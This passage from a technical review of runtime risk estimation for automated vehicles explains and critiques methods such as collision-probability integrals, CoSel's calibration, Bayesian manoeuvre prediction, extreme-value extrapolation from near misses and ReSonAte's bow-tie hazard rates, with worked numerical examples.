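Here x and y give the other road user's position relative to the car, θ its heading and v_o its speed, while v_e is the car's own speed. The probability density of each combination of these values is p, and s is the severity of the resulting collision. If all collisions were equally severe, s would be constant and R would be s times the collision probability.

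*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate this integral quickly enough for a motion planner. The planner can reject trajectories whose risk exceeds a limit, or search for the trajectory with the lowest risk. Either way, the planner keeps more distance from a road user whose position is uncertain, because more of that road user's possible positions would lead to contact.

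The integral rarely has an exact solution. Some methods draw thousands of random positions and count the collisions, which takes a lot of computing. Others replace each vehicle with a single circle, which is fast but crude. A circle around a car 5 metres long and 2.2 metres wide has a radius of 2.7 metres, so two cars driving side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide would count as colliding. Three overlapping circles with a radius of 1.4 metres each can cover the same car, and the circles of the two cars no longer overlap.

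Tolksdorf and colleagues represent each vehicle as several overlapping circles. For every distance and direction between two vehicles, their algorithm finds the range of headings at which any circle of one touches any circle of the other. It then calculates the probability of that range from the assumed distribution of headings and integrates numerically over all distances and directions. Because the circles enclose the whole vehicle, circles touch whenever the vehicles do, so the calculated collision probability cannot be lower than the true one if the assumed distributions are correct. If the prediction puts the other car in the wrong place, the calculated probability can be far too low.

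The circles also show which parts of the vehicles would collide. Each vehicle has three, for its front, middle and rear, so there are nine possible pairs, and each pair can have its own severity function. When several pairs touch at once, the algorithm averages their severities. Tolksdorf and colleagues based severity on kinetic energy and multiplied it by 20 when a front hits a side, by 5 when two fronts meet and by 1 for other pairs.

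Tolksdorf and colleagues' energy formula is only a rough approximation. The energy that deforms two colliding cars depends on the square of their closing speed. If one car travels at 15 m/s and the other at 5 m/s, the closing speed is 20 m/s in a head-on crash and 10 m/s in a rear-end crash, so the head-on crash releases four times as much energy. The formula instead adds the squared speeds in a head-on crash (225 + 25) and subtracts them in a rear-end crash (225 − 25), which makes the head-on crash only 1.25 times as severe. The weights have to correct for this error, and the paper does not derive them from injury data. Developers who adopt the method would need a better severity model, which Tolksdorf and colleagues also list as future work.

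In five simulated collisions used to demonstrate the method, the risk at the moment of contact was about a third higher in the head-on case than in the rear-end case. When another car hit the side, the risk was highest for an impact at the driver's door and 43 per cent lower for one near the rear. Each estimate took 0.26 milliseconds on a laptop with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 milliseconds with three, after a set-up of a few seconds for each vehicle shape. Including severity as well as collision probability added less than 0.01 milliseconds. With three circles, a planner that checks one trajectory at 20 moments against five road users would need about 43 milliseconds. Comparing 100 trajectories would take more than 4 seconds, so the planner would have to run many estimates in parallel.

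The paper does not compare its risk values with a reference value or with recorded traffic. Its test cases used a standard deviation of 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) for the heading, far more uncertainty than a car's sensors would normally leave about a moving vehicle's direction. The results show that the calculation is fast and ranks collisions in roughly the order its designers intended, but they do not show that the risk values match the danger on a real road.

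### Comparing predicted risk with observed collisions

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10 per cent of the movements assigned a 10 per cent collision risk would end in a collision. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) checked the calibration of a system that adds a risk check to an existing planner. The planner outputs a set of candidate trajectories, with one marked as preferred. A separate neural network, which can also use detections from roadside sensors and other vehicles, predicts what nearby road users will do over the next 4 seconds.

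For each detected road user, the network estimates the probability e that the road user exists, since a detection may be false, and the probabilities of six paths it might take. If q is the total probability of the paths that do not touch the car, the probability that this road user causes no collision is (1 − e) + e·q. CoSel multiplies these no-collision probabilities for all road users to get the probability that the car's trajectory is safe.

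Suppose a pedestrian exists with probability 0.9 and, if present, has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the car's path. The pedestrian's factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. If a second car certainly exists and has a 10 per cent chance of pulling out, its factor is 0.9. The product is about 0.66, so the risk is 0.34. This exceeds CoSel's limit of 0.3, so CoSel rejects the trajectory and selects the candidate within the limit that is closest to the planner's preferred trajectory. This is usually the same path at a lower speed. If no candidate is within the limit, CoSel accepts one from which the car could still brake safely to a stop.

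The calculation covers probability but not severity. A slow scrape against another car therefore counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at full speed.

Li and colleagues tested the calibration in the CARLA simulator, on 22 routes in two towns not used for training. At each of 5,962 moments, they calculated the risk of continuing at each of 15 constant speeds, then checked which of these trajectories would have hit a road user in the simulation log. The observed collision frequency was 0.24 where the predicted risk was 0.35, 0.46 where it was 0.65, and 0.57 where it was 0.75. CoSel's limit of 0.3 therefore allows an actual collision frequency of about 0.2. The risk in operation is lower, because the system repeats the check every 0.2 seconds and can usually still brake.

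In this range the errors make the car more cautious than intended. One possible cause is that the multiplication treats road users as independent, whereas two cars in a queue tend to brake together. If each has a 30 per cent chance of blocking the path, and they always do so at the same time, the true risk is 30 per cent but the calculation gives 51 per cent. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. If exactly one of two cars at a junction will pull out, with equal probability, a collision with one of them is certain, but the calculation gives a risk of 75 per cent. Li and colleagues describe independence as an approximation and plan to predict the movements of interacting road users jointly.

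Errors at low predicted risks are more dangerous. Of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero, 7.1 per cent hit a road user when the system used only the car's own detections. The share fell to 2.9 per cent with a roadside sensor and 2.4 per cent with all sources. Even when Li and colleagues replaced the predicted paths with the true ones, 1.8 per cent of the zero-risk trajectories still hit a road user, probably because the detectors had missed some road users. Zero was also a common prediction, given to the planner's top-ranked trajectory at 63 per cent of decisions on the 85 routes of the main driving test.

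A stricter limit on predicted risk would help only a little. Li and colleagues replayed 53 simulated scenarios with different limits and counted a decision as unsafe if it would have led to contact within 4 seconds. Without the risk check, 8.7 per cent of decisions were unsafe. A limit of 0.3 reduced this to 7.8 per cent and a limit of 0.1 to 7.3 per cent, but the stricter limit also raised the share of alarms in scenes without any conflict from 5.4 to 11.4 per cent. In the main driving test, CoSel had 31 collisions with other road users. In 27 of them, the predicted risk exceeded the limit during the 3 seconds before impact, so the system reacted but did not prevent the collision. At most four collisions happened because the limit was too loose.

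### Inferring a manoeuvre from its causes

The simplest prediction is that everyone keeps their present speed and direction, as in the time-to-collision formula. When Li and colleagues used this prediction in CoSel instead of the neural network, the share of trajectories rated zero-risk that hit someone rose from 2.8 to 8.9 per cent. This prediction can't account for a driver's change of plan until the driver has begun to act on it.

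Human drivers often expect a lane change early because they notice that the car beside them is closing on a slow lorry or that its lane is about to end. *SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposed giving automated vehicles this kind of knowledge and outlined a systematic process for assuring the method before use, which earlier methods lacked. Its monitor uses a Bayesian network, in which nodes represent uncertain facts and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values.

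A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 2 per cent of drivers in the next lane change lanes within a few seconds when the road ahead of them is clear, but 30 per cent do so when they are closing on a slow lorry and have a gap beside them. Suppose also that 60 per cent of cars drift towards the lane marking when their drivers are about to change lanes, and 5 per cent do so otherwise.

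Before any drift is visible, the network already gives a probability of 30 per cent behind the lorry and 2 per cent on the clear road. If the car then drifts, the probability behind the lorry becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84

On the clear road, the same drift raises the probability to only 0.20, because most drifting cars there are wandering within their lane. A method that considers only motion would treat both cars alike, even though the same drift implies a different probability in each situation.

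SINADRA turns the manoeuvre probabilities into a range of possible trajectories and calculates the risk from these. If the car behind expects another car to change lanes in front of it and slows at 2 m/s² for 2 seconds before that car moves, it is 4 m/s slower and 4 metres further back than it would otherwise have been when the other car arrives. Reich and Trapp's institute later released the software as open source. The published demonstration ran in the CARLA simulator and covered one example, the risk that the vehicle ahead will brake.

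Schneider and colleagues suggest adjusting the parameters of the RSS safe-distance rules with such estimates while the car is driving. This could reduce the excessive caution that critics of RSS object to. If the network assigns a low probability to a lane change or sudden braking, the car could keep a shorter gap. The proof would still hold for the assumed braking limit, but that limit would depend on a probability that someone has to check.

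### Tests on recorded motorway traffic

Lane-change prediction is the best-tested part of this approach. Researchers often use highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (2023) describes a method that converts measurements, such as the time to collision with surrounding vehicles, into verbal categories. It stores the relations between these categories in a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements, and then uses Bayesian inference to calculate the probability of a lane change.

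On the highD data, the method reached an F1 score of 97.95 per cent two seconds before a lane change and 93.60 per cent three seconds before. The F1 score is high only when both precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that trigger an alarm, are high. Two seconds, or 60 metres of travel at 30 m/s, gives a following car useful time to react.

The number of false alarms a driver would experience also depends on how common lane changes are. Suppose a predictor is right for 98 per cent of the cars that change lanes and for 98 per cent of those that do not, and that one car in 50 is about to change lanes. Of 2,500 cars, the 50 that change lanes would then trigger 49 correct alarms, and the 2,450 that stay in their lane would trigger 49 false ones, so half of the alarms would be false. A car that braked at every alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and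 would surprise the drivers behind it. Combining the probability of a lane change with the severity of a possible collision, and slowing only gently, reduces this problem.

The recorded lane changes were also nearly all harmless. Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2025) note that most research predicts safe lane changes, although abrupt and risky ones cause many accidents. Existing accident datasets often contain only images and lack the measurements that a predictor needs. The researchers therefore took safe lane changes from highD and collected risky ones in the CARLA simulator, so that they could train and test on both. However, the predictor could partly learn to distinguish recorded from simulated traffic rather than safe from risky behaviour.

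Other methods combine causes with motion over time. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which carries its probabilities forward from one moment to the next, so a steady sideways drift affects its estimates much more than a single twitch. The network uses positions, sideways speed, distance and time to collision to estimate whether another vehicle is moving across and whether the sideways and lengthwise gaps are safe. It led to fewer crashes than conventional approaches in critical high-speed situations and performed about as well at low speed. It gives less warning than a network that also includes the lorry ahead, because most of its inputs describe motion that has already begun.

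### Risk indicators learned by neural networks

Engineers can also train a neural network to output a risk value directly, without predicting trajectories separately. In 2018, Patrik Feth and colleagues trained a deep network to estimate a risk metric from a car's front-camera images. In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) criticised such networks for relying mainly on distance and speed.

LADRI adds readings from radar, lidar, ultrasonic sensors, the wheels, the engine and the pedals. From these, a network estimates the severity and controllability of the current situation, two of the three ratings in ISO 26262. Patel and Liggesmeyer demonstrated it in a driving simulator with two faults. In one, a car following another at 60 km/h accelerated on its own. In the other, a car braked for no reason with another vehicle behind it. The indicator rose faster when the unintended acceleration was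 stronger. Patel and Liggesmeyer conclude that the model responds accurately, but they give no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that the network cannot provide an explanation for its output.

In the doctoral thesis *Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles*, Chia (2025) tested a learned risk indicator on real roads. The software rates the pedestrians and vehicles it detects in the camera image, compares this rating with how the car is steering, accelerating or braking, and combines the two into one number. Chia examined a high, a medium and a low value from each of three loops of a route. These nine scenarios show that the software works outside a simulator, but they are too few to establish how often a high number precedes an accident.

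### Combining perceived and physical risk

Choosing a training signal for all these networks is difficult because crashes are rare and no sensor measures risk directly. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), Xiong, Wang and colleagues constructed a signal from two parts. One is a field that describes how drivers perceive danger along the road ahead. It is strongest close to the car and fades to zero at a distance that increases with speed. The field widens with distance and in bends.

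The other part describes the physical consequences. Each nearby vehicle adds a cost that depends on its kinetic energy and the energy of its motion relative to the car, and the cost spreads a little beyond the vehicle's outline. Multiplying the perceived field by the cost gives the risk. A neural network learns to predict this risk from the past movements of all vehicles in the scene, so researchers can search large recordings without calculating the fields for every frame.

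This product resembles expected severity, but it does not multiply a measured probability by a measured harm. Xiong and colleagues take the logarithm of the kinetic energy. For a 1,500 kg car, doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s quadruples the energy but raises its logarithm by only about 12 per cent. This compression may help when ranking scenes, but it makes the result a poor measure of how much worse one crash would be than another.

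The network's training data came from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic from several countries, and its test data came from FLUID, recordings from busy city junctions with traffic lights. FLUID includes labels for risky events. The AUC, one measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen risky sample above a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for a perfect metric.

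| Metric | AUC | Share of risky samples in its top 100 | Share in its top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time (time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it) | 0.501 | 0.67 | 0.584 |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | 0.493 | 0.72 | 0.593 |
| Time headway (time gap to the vehicle ahead) | 0.676 | 0.98 | 0.732 |
| PODAR, an earlier combined risk metric | 0.726 | 0.89 | 0.768 |
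| Network of Xiong and colleagues | 0.792 | 0.95 | 0.799 |

The new network ranks the whole set best, but simple time headway is slightly better at finding the top 100. The two weakest metrics scored about 60 per cent. A metric that ranks at random scores roughly the share of risky samples in the set, so that share was probably about 60 per cent. Risky samples are rare in ordinary traffic, so the same network would produce a much lower share of correct alarms on a long motorway recording.

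Xiong and colleagues also show one rear-end collision from FLUID. Their risk value rose steadily for about three seconds before contact, whereas the inverse of time to collision jumped only just before contact. Earlier warning is valuable, but one collision does not show how often the risk value rises this way when no collision follows.

### How well criticality metrics identify danger

Studying near misses instead of accidents goes back at least to work that General Motors popularised in 1968. This practice assumes that the situations a metric flags resemble those in which people crash. Westhofen and colleagues define a metric's validity as how closely the metric represents the actual probability and severity of an accident. Their review gives no general validity score for each metric, because validity depends on the type of situation, the prediction model and other implementation details.

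They also distinguish low sensitivity, where a metric overlooks critical situations, from low specificity, where it flags harmless ones. Someone searching a recording for dangerous scenes can tolerate many false alarms at first, because a second filter or a person can remove them. A planner has to avoid both errors, since it must determine when continuing is safe.

Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, compared several metrics on the same data. They found that real accident datasets record facts such as the time of day and the driver's age but not the vehicles' speeds and dimensions, so they used DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes modelled on US crash reports, with 161,744 frames and about 5.5 million labelled objects.

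| Metric | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| RSS safe distance | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Time to accident (time left when someone begins to evade) | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Random forest, a learned classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Time to collision almost never flags a harmless object, but it misses most of the objects labelled critical, and its recall for pedestrians fell to 0.03. Time to accident flags nearly every object. Gamerdinger and colleagues designed a metric that allows for a pedestrian turning in any direction. Its F1 score for pedestrians was 0.57, compared with 0.39 for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

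The meaning of these numbers depends on how objects were labelled. Gamerdinger and colleagues used two labelling methods. One marks an object as critical if time to collision, RSS and a third metric all flag it, so it partly tests the metrics against themselves. The other marks every object that collides with the car or could reach its path under assumed limits on steering, which includes many objects that never come close to hitting the car. The recall of 0.08 therefore means that time to collision flags few of the objects these rules count as critical, not that it would miss 92 per cent of crashes.

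The random forest's labels come from rules that use positions, speeds, sizes and object types, and the classifier receives the same quantities as inputs. It can therefore score well by learning the rules, even if the rules don't predict crashes. Gamerdinger and colleagues also chose the classifier's alarm threshold on the test data, which makes its score somewhat too high. A stronger test would compare metrics calculated before real collisions with the same metrics from similar situations that ended harmlessly.

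### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value methods estimate how often events more extreme than any in the data occur, so they can use the near misses in a crash-free traffic recording to estimate how often crashes happen. Hydrologists use the same methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

For traffic, an engineer chooses a metric that has a known value at the moment of a crash. Time to collision is suitable because it is zero on contact. The engineer then sets a threshold, such as 2 seconds, and collects all near misses below it. The excess y is how far each near miss went beyond the threshold, so a time to collision of 1.5 seconds gives y = 0.5, and a crash corresponds to y = 2. If the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses should approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

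P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger excesses become rare. The engineer estimates both from the near misses, calculates the probability for y = 2, and multiplies it by the number of near misses per hour to estimate the number of crashes per hour.

The estimate is very sensitive to the shape. If σ is 0.4 seconds, the distribution gives the following results:

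| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.2 | None |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the uncertainty covers most of the table. The data could be compatible with both one crash per hundred or so near misses and no crashes. With 10,000 near misses, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and the extrapolation is much more useful.

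The method also assumes that near misses and crashes belong to the same distribution and differ only in degree, and more data cannot correct this problem. Many near misses involve attentive drivers who notice the danger and brake hard, while some crashes involve a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone and never brakes. If a recording contains only attentive drivers, extrapolating from it estimates only how often attentive drivers crash. An automated vehicle might crash for other reasons, such as failing to detect an obstacle, so its own near misses are a better basis for estimating its crash risk than those of human drivers. Engineers can check the method by comparing its estimate with the number of crashes on the same road over the following years.

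### What recorded traffic cannot show

Crashes are so rare that most recordings contain too few to check risk estimates against. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Waymo, which operates automated taxis, that searched 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual situations, such as a flock of birds crossing the road, and selected 0.03 per cent of the data. Driving that distance at an average of 30 miles an hour takes about 213,000 hours. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so they would be expected to cause about 0.2 fatal accidents in that time.

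Calibration is hard to check for low risks because recorded traffic contains few crashes. A predicted risk of 0.35 is easy to test, since about a third of such cases should end in contact. But if 10,000 recorded lane changes include no crash, the crash probability could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95 per cent confidence, so the data cannot confirm a prediction of one in a million. Risk estimates for ordinary driving therefore depend on extrapolation, even if the same model is well calibrated for dangerous situations.

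Recorded road users also do not react to the vehicle under test. Suppose a recorded car follows 20 metres behind another at the same speed, and the researcher replaces the front car with an automated one that brakes at 3 m/s² where the original driver did not. The recorded follower keeps its speed and reaches the automated car after about 3.7 seconds. The replay counts this as a collision, although a real driver would probably have braked, so it penalises a cautious planner for slowing down.

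The error can also go the other way. If the original driver made room for a merging car, the merging driver may have relied on this. If an automated car closes the gap in a replay, the merging car can still move in exactly as before, although a real driver might have hesitated, swerved or stopped at the end of the lane. In both cases, we can't tell from the replay what would have happened.

CoSel's calibration test has this limitation too, because it ran the 15 trajectories at each moment against a fixed log. The other road user could probably have avoided some of the observed contacts, so an observed frequency of 0.24 does not mean that 24 per cent of such situations would end in a crash.

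Other road users can react in a simulator, but only as its programmers specify. In a separate test, Li and colleagues staged 72 difficult scenarios with pedestrians and vehicles that followed fixed scripts. CoSel had 13 collisions with pedestrians. In nine of them, the pedestrian collided with the right side of the moving car. In the other four, the pedestrian collided with the front of the car after it had slowed to less than 0.5 m/s. Most people would stop before walking into a nearly stationary car, so these collisions are partly due to the script.

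## Hazard rates that change with weather, faults and sensor quality

Methods that predict other road users' movements cover only the next few seconds and usually assume that the vehicle's own sensors and brakes work properly. A car with a blurred camera in heavy rain is more likely to crash in the next minute, even if the road ahead is empty now. A hazard rate, the expected number of dangerous events per unit of time, can express this danger because it can rise as soon as the rain gets heavier or a sensor fails, before any obstacle appears.

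ReSonAte, short for Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems, calculates such hazard rates while a vehicle is running. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) based it on a diagram that safety engineers often draw before a system goes into use, and tested it on a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle.

### Following a threat through the barriers

A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident could develop, with threats on the left and consequences on the right. All the paths between them pass through one top event in the middle, the moment when the system loses control of the hazard. Barriers on the paths to the left of the top event can prevent it, and those to the right can stop it from causing harm.

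In Hartsell and colleagues' driving example, the hazard is a collision with something on the road. The two threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path, and the top event is the car approaching one of them too fast. The car's main controller, a neural network that uses camera images, is the barrier that should prevent this. If it fails, radar-based automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision.

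ReSonAte adds numbers to the diagram. Each threat has a frequency and each barrier has a probability of success, and both can depend on the weather, on faults in the vehicle and on the outputs of runtime monitors. If a threat occurs T times a minute and the barriers on its path succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the collision rate is:

λ = T (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With more barriers there are more factors, and with several threats the rates add up at the top event.

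Suppose a car meets 2 threats a minute. In good conditions, the main controller handles 90 per cent of them and emergency braking handles 95 per cent of the rest. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 a minute, or one collision in 100 minutes. Now suppose that heavy rain and a blurred camera reduce these success rates to 60 and 80 per cent. The collision rate becomes 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 a minute. Collisions are 16 times as frequent because the controller and emergency braking are each four times as likely to fail when needed.

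If collisions happen at random at a constant rate of λ per minute, the probability of at least one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt). For one minute, this gives 1 per cent in good conditions and 15 per cent in bad ones.

The rate measures only how often a collision happens. ReSonAte gives each event a fixed severity class, such as "minor" or "catastrophic", regardless of impact speed, and engineers can set a maximum acceptable rate for each class. Hartsell and colleagues list changing severity as future work.

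### Fitting the probabilities in a simulator

Hartsell and colleagues measured how often a barrier succeeds by simulating scenes with only one threat each. Any top event in these scenes must result from that threat getting past the barrier, so the share of scenes with a top event is the barrier's failure probability. For the main controller, they used 300 scenes in which the car approached a slow or stationary vehicle from behind, with varying weather and camera faults.

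Seven quantities affected this barrier. Six were yes-or-no signals from detectors that check each of three cameras for blur and for blocked images. The seventh came from a neural network that measures how unfamiliar the scene looks, for example because it is unusually bright. The six detectors alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenes provide fewer than five per combination on average. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each quantity separately and then combined the results.

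For a yes-or-no signal, they counted the n scenes in which it had a given value and the k of those in which the top event occurred. They then applied Laplace's rule of succession:

P(success) = 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2)

If the controller failed in 14 of 50 scenes with a blurred left camera, its estimated probability of success would be 1 − 15/52, or about 0.71. Adding 1 to the failures and 2 to the scenes keeps a small sample from giving an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. With no failures in 10 scenes, the estimate is 0.92 instead of 1. For the unfamiliarity measure, which varies continuously, the estimate comes from a fitted S-shaped curve.

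The combination works like a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent of each other. With m quantities s₁ to s_m, it gives:

P(success | all) = P(success | s₁) × … × P(success | s_m) / P(success)^(m−1)

Suppose the controller succeeds in 80 per cent of all scenes, 70 per cent of those with a blurred camera and 60 per cent of those with a blocked camera. For scenes with both faults, the formula gives a success rate of 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.525, or 52.5 per cent.

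The formula can also give impossible results. If the controller succeeds in 80 per cent of scenes overall and in 90 per cent under each of two favourable conditions, the combined probability is 1.01. Engineers have to cap it at 1, and the excess is a sign that the quantities are not independent. Cameras are probably not independent, since their views may overlap. Losing one might then do little harm, while losing all three would leave the controller blind, and separate estimates for each camera cannot represent this difference.

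### Results for a car and an underwater vehicle

Hartsell and colleagues then had the car drive through 46 scenes in the CARLA simulator, with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also made some images too bright, blurred them or blocked part of the view. For each of 608 runs, they compared the estimated collision rate with the number of collisions. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute.

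They compared ReSonAte with a model that always predicts this average, using the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the collisions that actually occurred. A value closer to zero is better. The fixed rate scored −740.7 and ReSonAte −709.8. This is strong evidence that ReSonAte's changing rate follows the danger, especially as the fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from the same collisions. But a difference of 30.9 over 608 runs makes a typical result only about 5 per cent more probable under ReSonAte. Some of the variation is chance, which no model could predict. At a rate of 0.83 collisions per minute, about 44 per cent of one-minute runs would have no collision.

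A few of the generated scenes were also used to fit the probabilities, so the test results may be slightly too favourable. ReSonAte overestimated the danger when its estimate exceeded one collision a minute. This matters little in practice, because a car with an estimate that high should stop anyway.

The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.4 metres in the shorter time and 3.3 metres in the longer one, so monitoring delays the car's reactions unless it runs in parallel with the controller. Hartsell and colleagues also smoothed the rate over 20 estimates. At the longer cycle time, 20 estimates span more than 4 seconds, so the smoothed rate would take seconds to fully reflect a sudden fault.

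The underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. Hartsell and colleagues fitted the probabilities in its risk model to 350 simulated scenarios. In the run they report, one of the six thrusters lost much of its power after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle's software redistributed the work among the thrusters. A separate fault detector triggered the redistribution, so the run shows that the estimate responds to a fault and to the vehicle's compensation for it, but not that the estimate helped to avoid a collision.

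### What the rate depends on

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently in any given state. Rain that weakens both cameras and radar does not break this condition if the state includes rain, but a shared cause missing from the state can. Suppose the main controller fails 10 per cent of the time overall and emergency braking 5 per cent, so that multiplying gives a joint failure probability of 0.5 per cent. If black ice defeats both in 2 per cent of cases and the state does not include ice, the true joint probability is about 2.2 per cent.

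Engineers can avoid this error by measuring emergency braking only in runs where the main controller has already failed, which ReSonAte's method for barriers after the top event allows. The measured probability then includes the effect of the shared cause, but only if black ice occurs in the simulator about as often as it does on real roads.

ReSonAte's driving test also gave the system the true weather. A real car sometimes can't determine the weather and must then average over the possible conditions. The published equations average the top-event rate and the later barriers' failure probability separately and then multiply them, which underestimates the collision rate when the same condition raises both. If the good and bad conditions from the earlier example are equally probable, the correct average is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085 collisions a minute. Multiplying the separate averages gives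 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, about a quarter too low.

A fault that the monitors miss causes a larger error, because the rate stays at 0.01 when it should be 0.16. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) calculated that their design could meet a target of one dangerous failure in 10 million flight hours only if the monitor missed fewer than 9 faults in 10,000 (coverage above 0.9991). ReSonAte's image monitors had F1 scores of 97 to 99 per cent in their own tests, which is good for image analysis but could still mean many more misses than that.

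The most serious limitation is that the simulated car crashed about 50 times an hour. Its barriers failed so often that 300 scenes were enough to estimate their failure rates. The barriers of a car fit for public roads might not fail once in 300 scenes, and Laplace's rule would then give each a failure probability of 1 in 302, however good it was. With two threats a minute and two such barriers, the estimate would be one collision every 760 hours.

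The estimates for different conditions would also become misleading. If 280 of the scenes were dry and 20 snowy, and the car never failed, the rule would give a failure probability of 0.4 per cent on dry roads and 4.5 per cent in snow, so the car would slow down in snow only because the engineers had tested it less there.

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes software that searches for dangerous scenes instead of drawing them at random. Some of the team also developed ReSonAte. The software scores each simulated scene by its average hazard rate and the car's traffic violations, then uses the scores to choose the next scene. High-risk scenes made up 83 and 92 per cent of those found by its two search methods, compared with 66 per cent for random sampling.

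The search provides more failures to learn from, but the resulting scenes no longer represent ordinary driving. If most scenes with a blurred camera also have heavy rain, the blur will seem more harmful than it is. Engineers would have to correct for this before fitting probabilities.

### Certificates and rules instead of rates

When engineers cannot justify a probability, they can write conditions that are either true or false. The certificates that let a baler control a tractor, which Schneider and colleagues call conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), use such conditions. For each guarantee, a ConSert lists what the machine needs from other machines and what it must be able to confirm while running.

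For example, a baler's maker might allow automatic steering at up to 12 km/h if the tractor guarantees to detect a steering fault within 0.2 seconds, and at up to 6 km/h if detection takes up to 0.4 seconds. In both cases the tractor travels at most about 0.7 metres before it detects the fault. The maker might also require a good satellite position. When the machines connect, those that depend on no others work out their guarantees first and pass them on, so that the baler can then work out its own. If the satellite signal later fades, the baler falls back to a weaker guarantee, such as handing the steering back to the driver.

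Experts check every combination by hand before the machine goes on sale. The software that evaluates the conditions uses simple logic, so engineers can build it to existing safety standards. However, a ConSert covers only the variants its authors foresaw, and it changes the machine's behaviour in coarse steps.

*Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) notes that any check with a yes-or-no result can serve as a condition, so a ConSert could require the estimated collision rate to stay below a limit. The reliability of that check would depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

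The STATUS framework applies rules to the hazard analysis itself. In *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Haupt (2025) extended the analysis that ISO 26262 requires to include the moving road users in each hazardous event. Haupt stored the results in an ontology, a formal description of types of things and the relations between them, and added safety rules. While the car drives, the software compares the current scene with the stored results and rules to infer the risk.

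Haupt demonstrated in simulated scenarios that STATUS could infer risk during the drive of a motorway pilot, but did not assess whether it reduced crashes. The rules also rely on the expert judgements of the original analysis, but unlike ReSonAte's probabilities, each rule is a statement that a reviewer can read and dispute.

### Acting on the estimate

Hartsell and colleagues left the use of ReSonAte for control to future work. They suggested that when the hazard rate passes a threshold, a vehicle should carry out a contingency plan, such as stopping the car or surfacing the underwater vehicle. Less drastic responses are often enough.

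Slowing down gives the controller and the brakes more time, so it should raise each barrier's probability of success. It also reduces the number of threats that a car meets per minute, but not always the number it meets per journey. A car driving at half the speed passes half as many crossings per minute but the same number over the same route. A limit on collisions per minute can therefore make a slow journey look safer than it is, so engineers may prefer a limit per kilometre.

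Wider margins are another option. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. If one vehicle's sensor readings become less certain, the platoon can increase the minimum distance between vehicles.

Some machines can also change their configuration. Johansen and Utne (2022) designed a controller for autonomous ships that weighs risk against operating costs and can switch to different machinery, another control mode or a lower speed. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* describes an underwater vehicle that works beneath ice, where it cannot simply surface. The vehicle chooses the behaviour that achieves most of its mission while keeping the predicted risk below a limit.

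If nothing else reduces the risk enough, the machine needs a fallback state that it can safely remain in. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a robot that inspects nuclear sites has a software layer between the operator's commands and the motors. If the radiation dose exceeds a critical threshold, the layer halts the robot, which stays where it is until people recover it.

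Stopping is not always safe. Gleirscher defines a safe state as any state whose risk is below a set budget, so whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes an off-road vehicle that detects an obstacle while climbing a slope. The collision-avoidance system slows the vehicle, which then loses grip, begins to slide and may roll over. An expert driver might hit the obstacle on purpose and reach a safe state later, on better ground.

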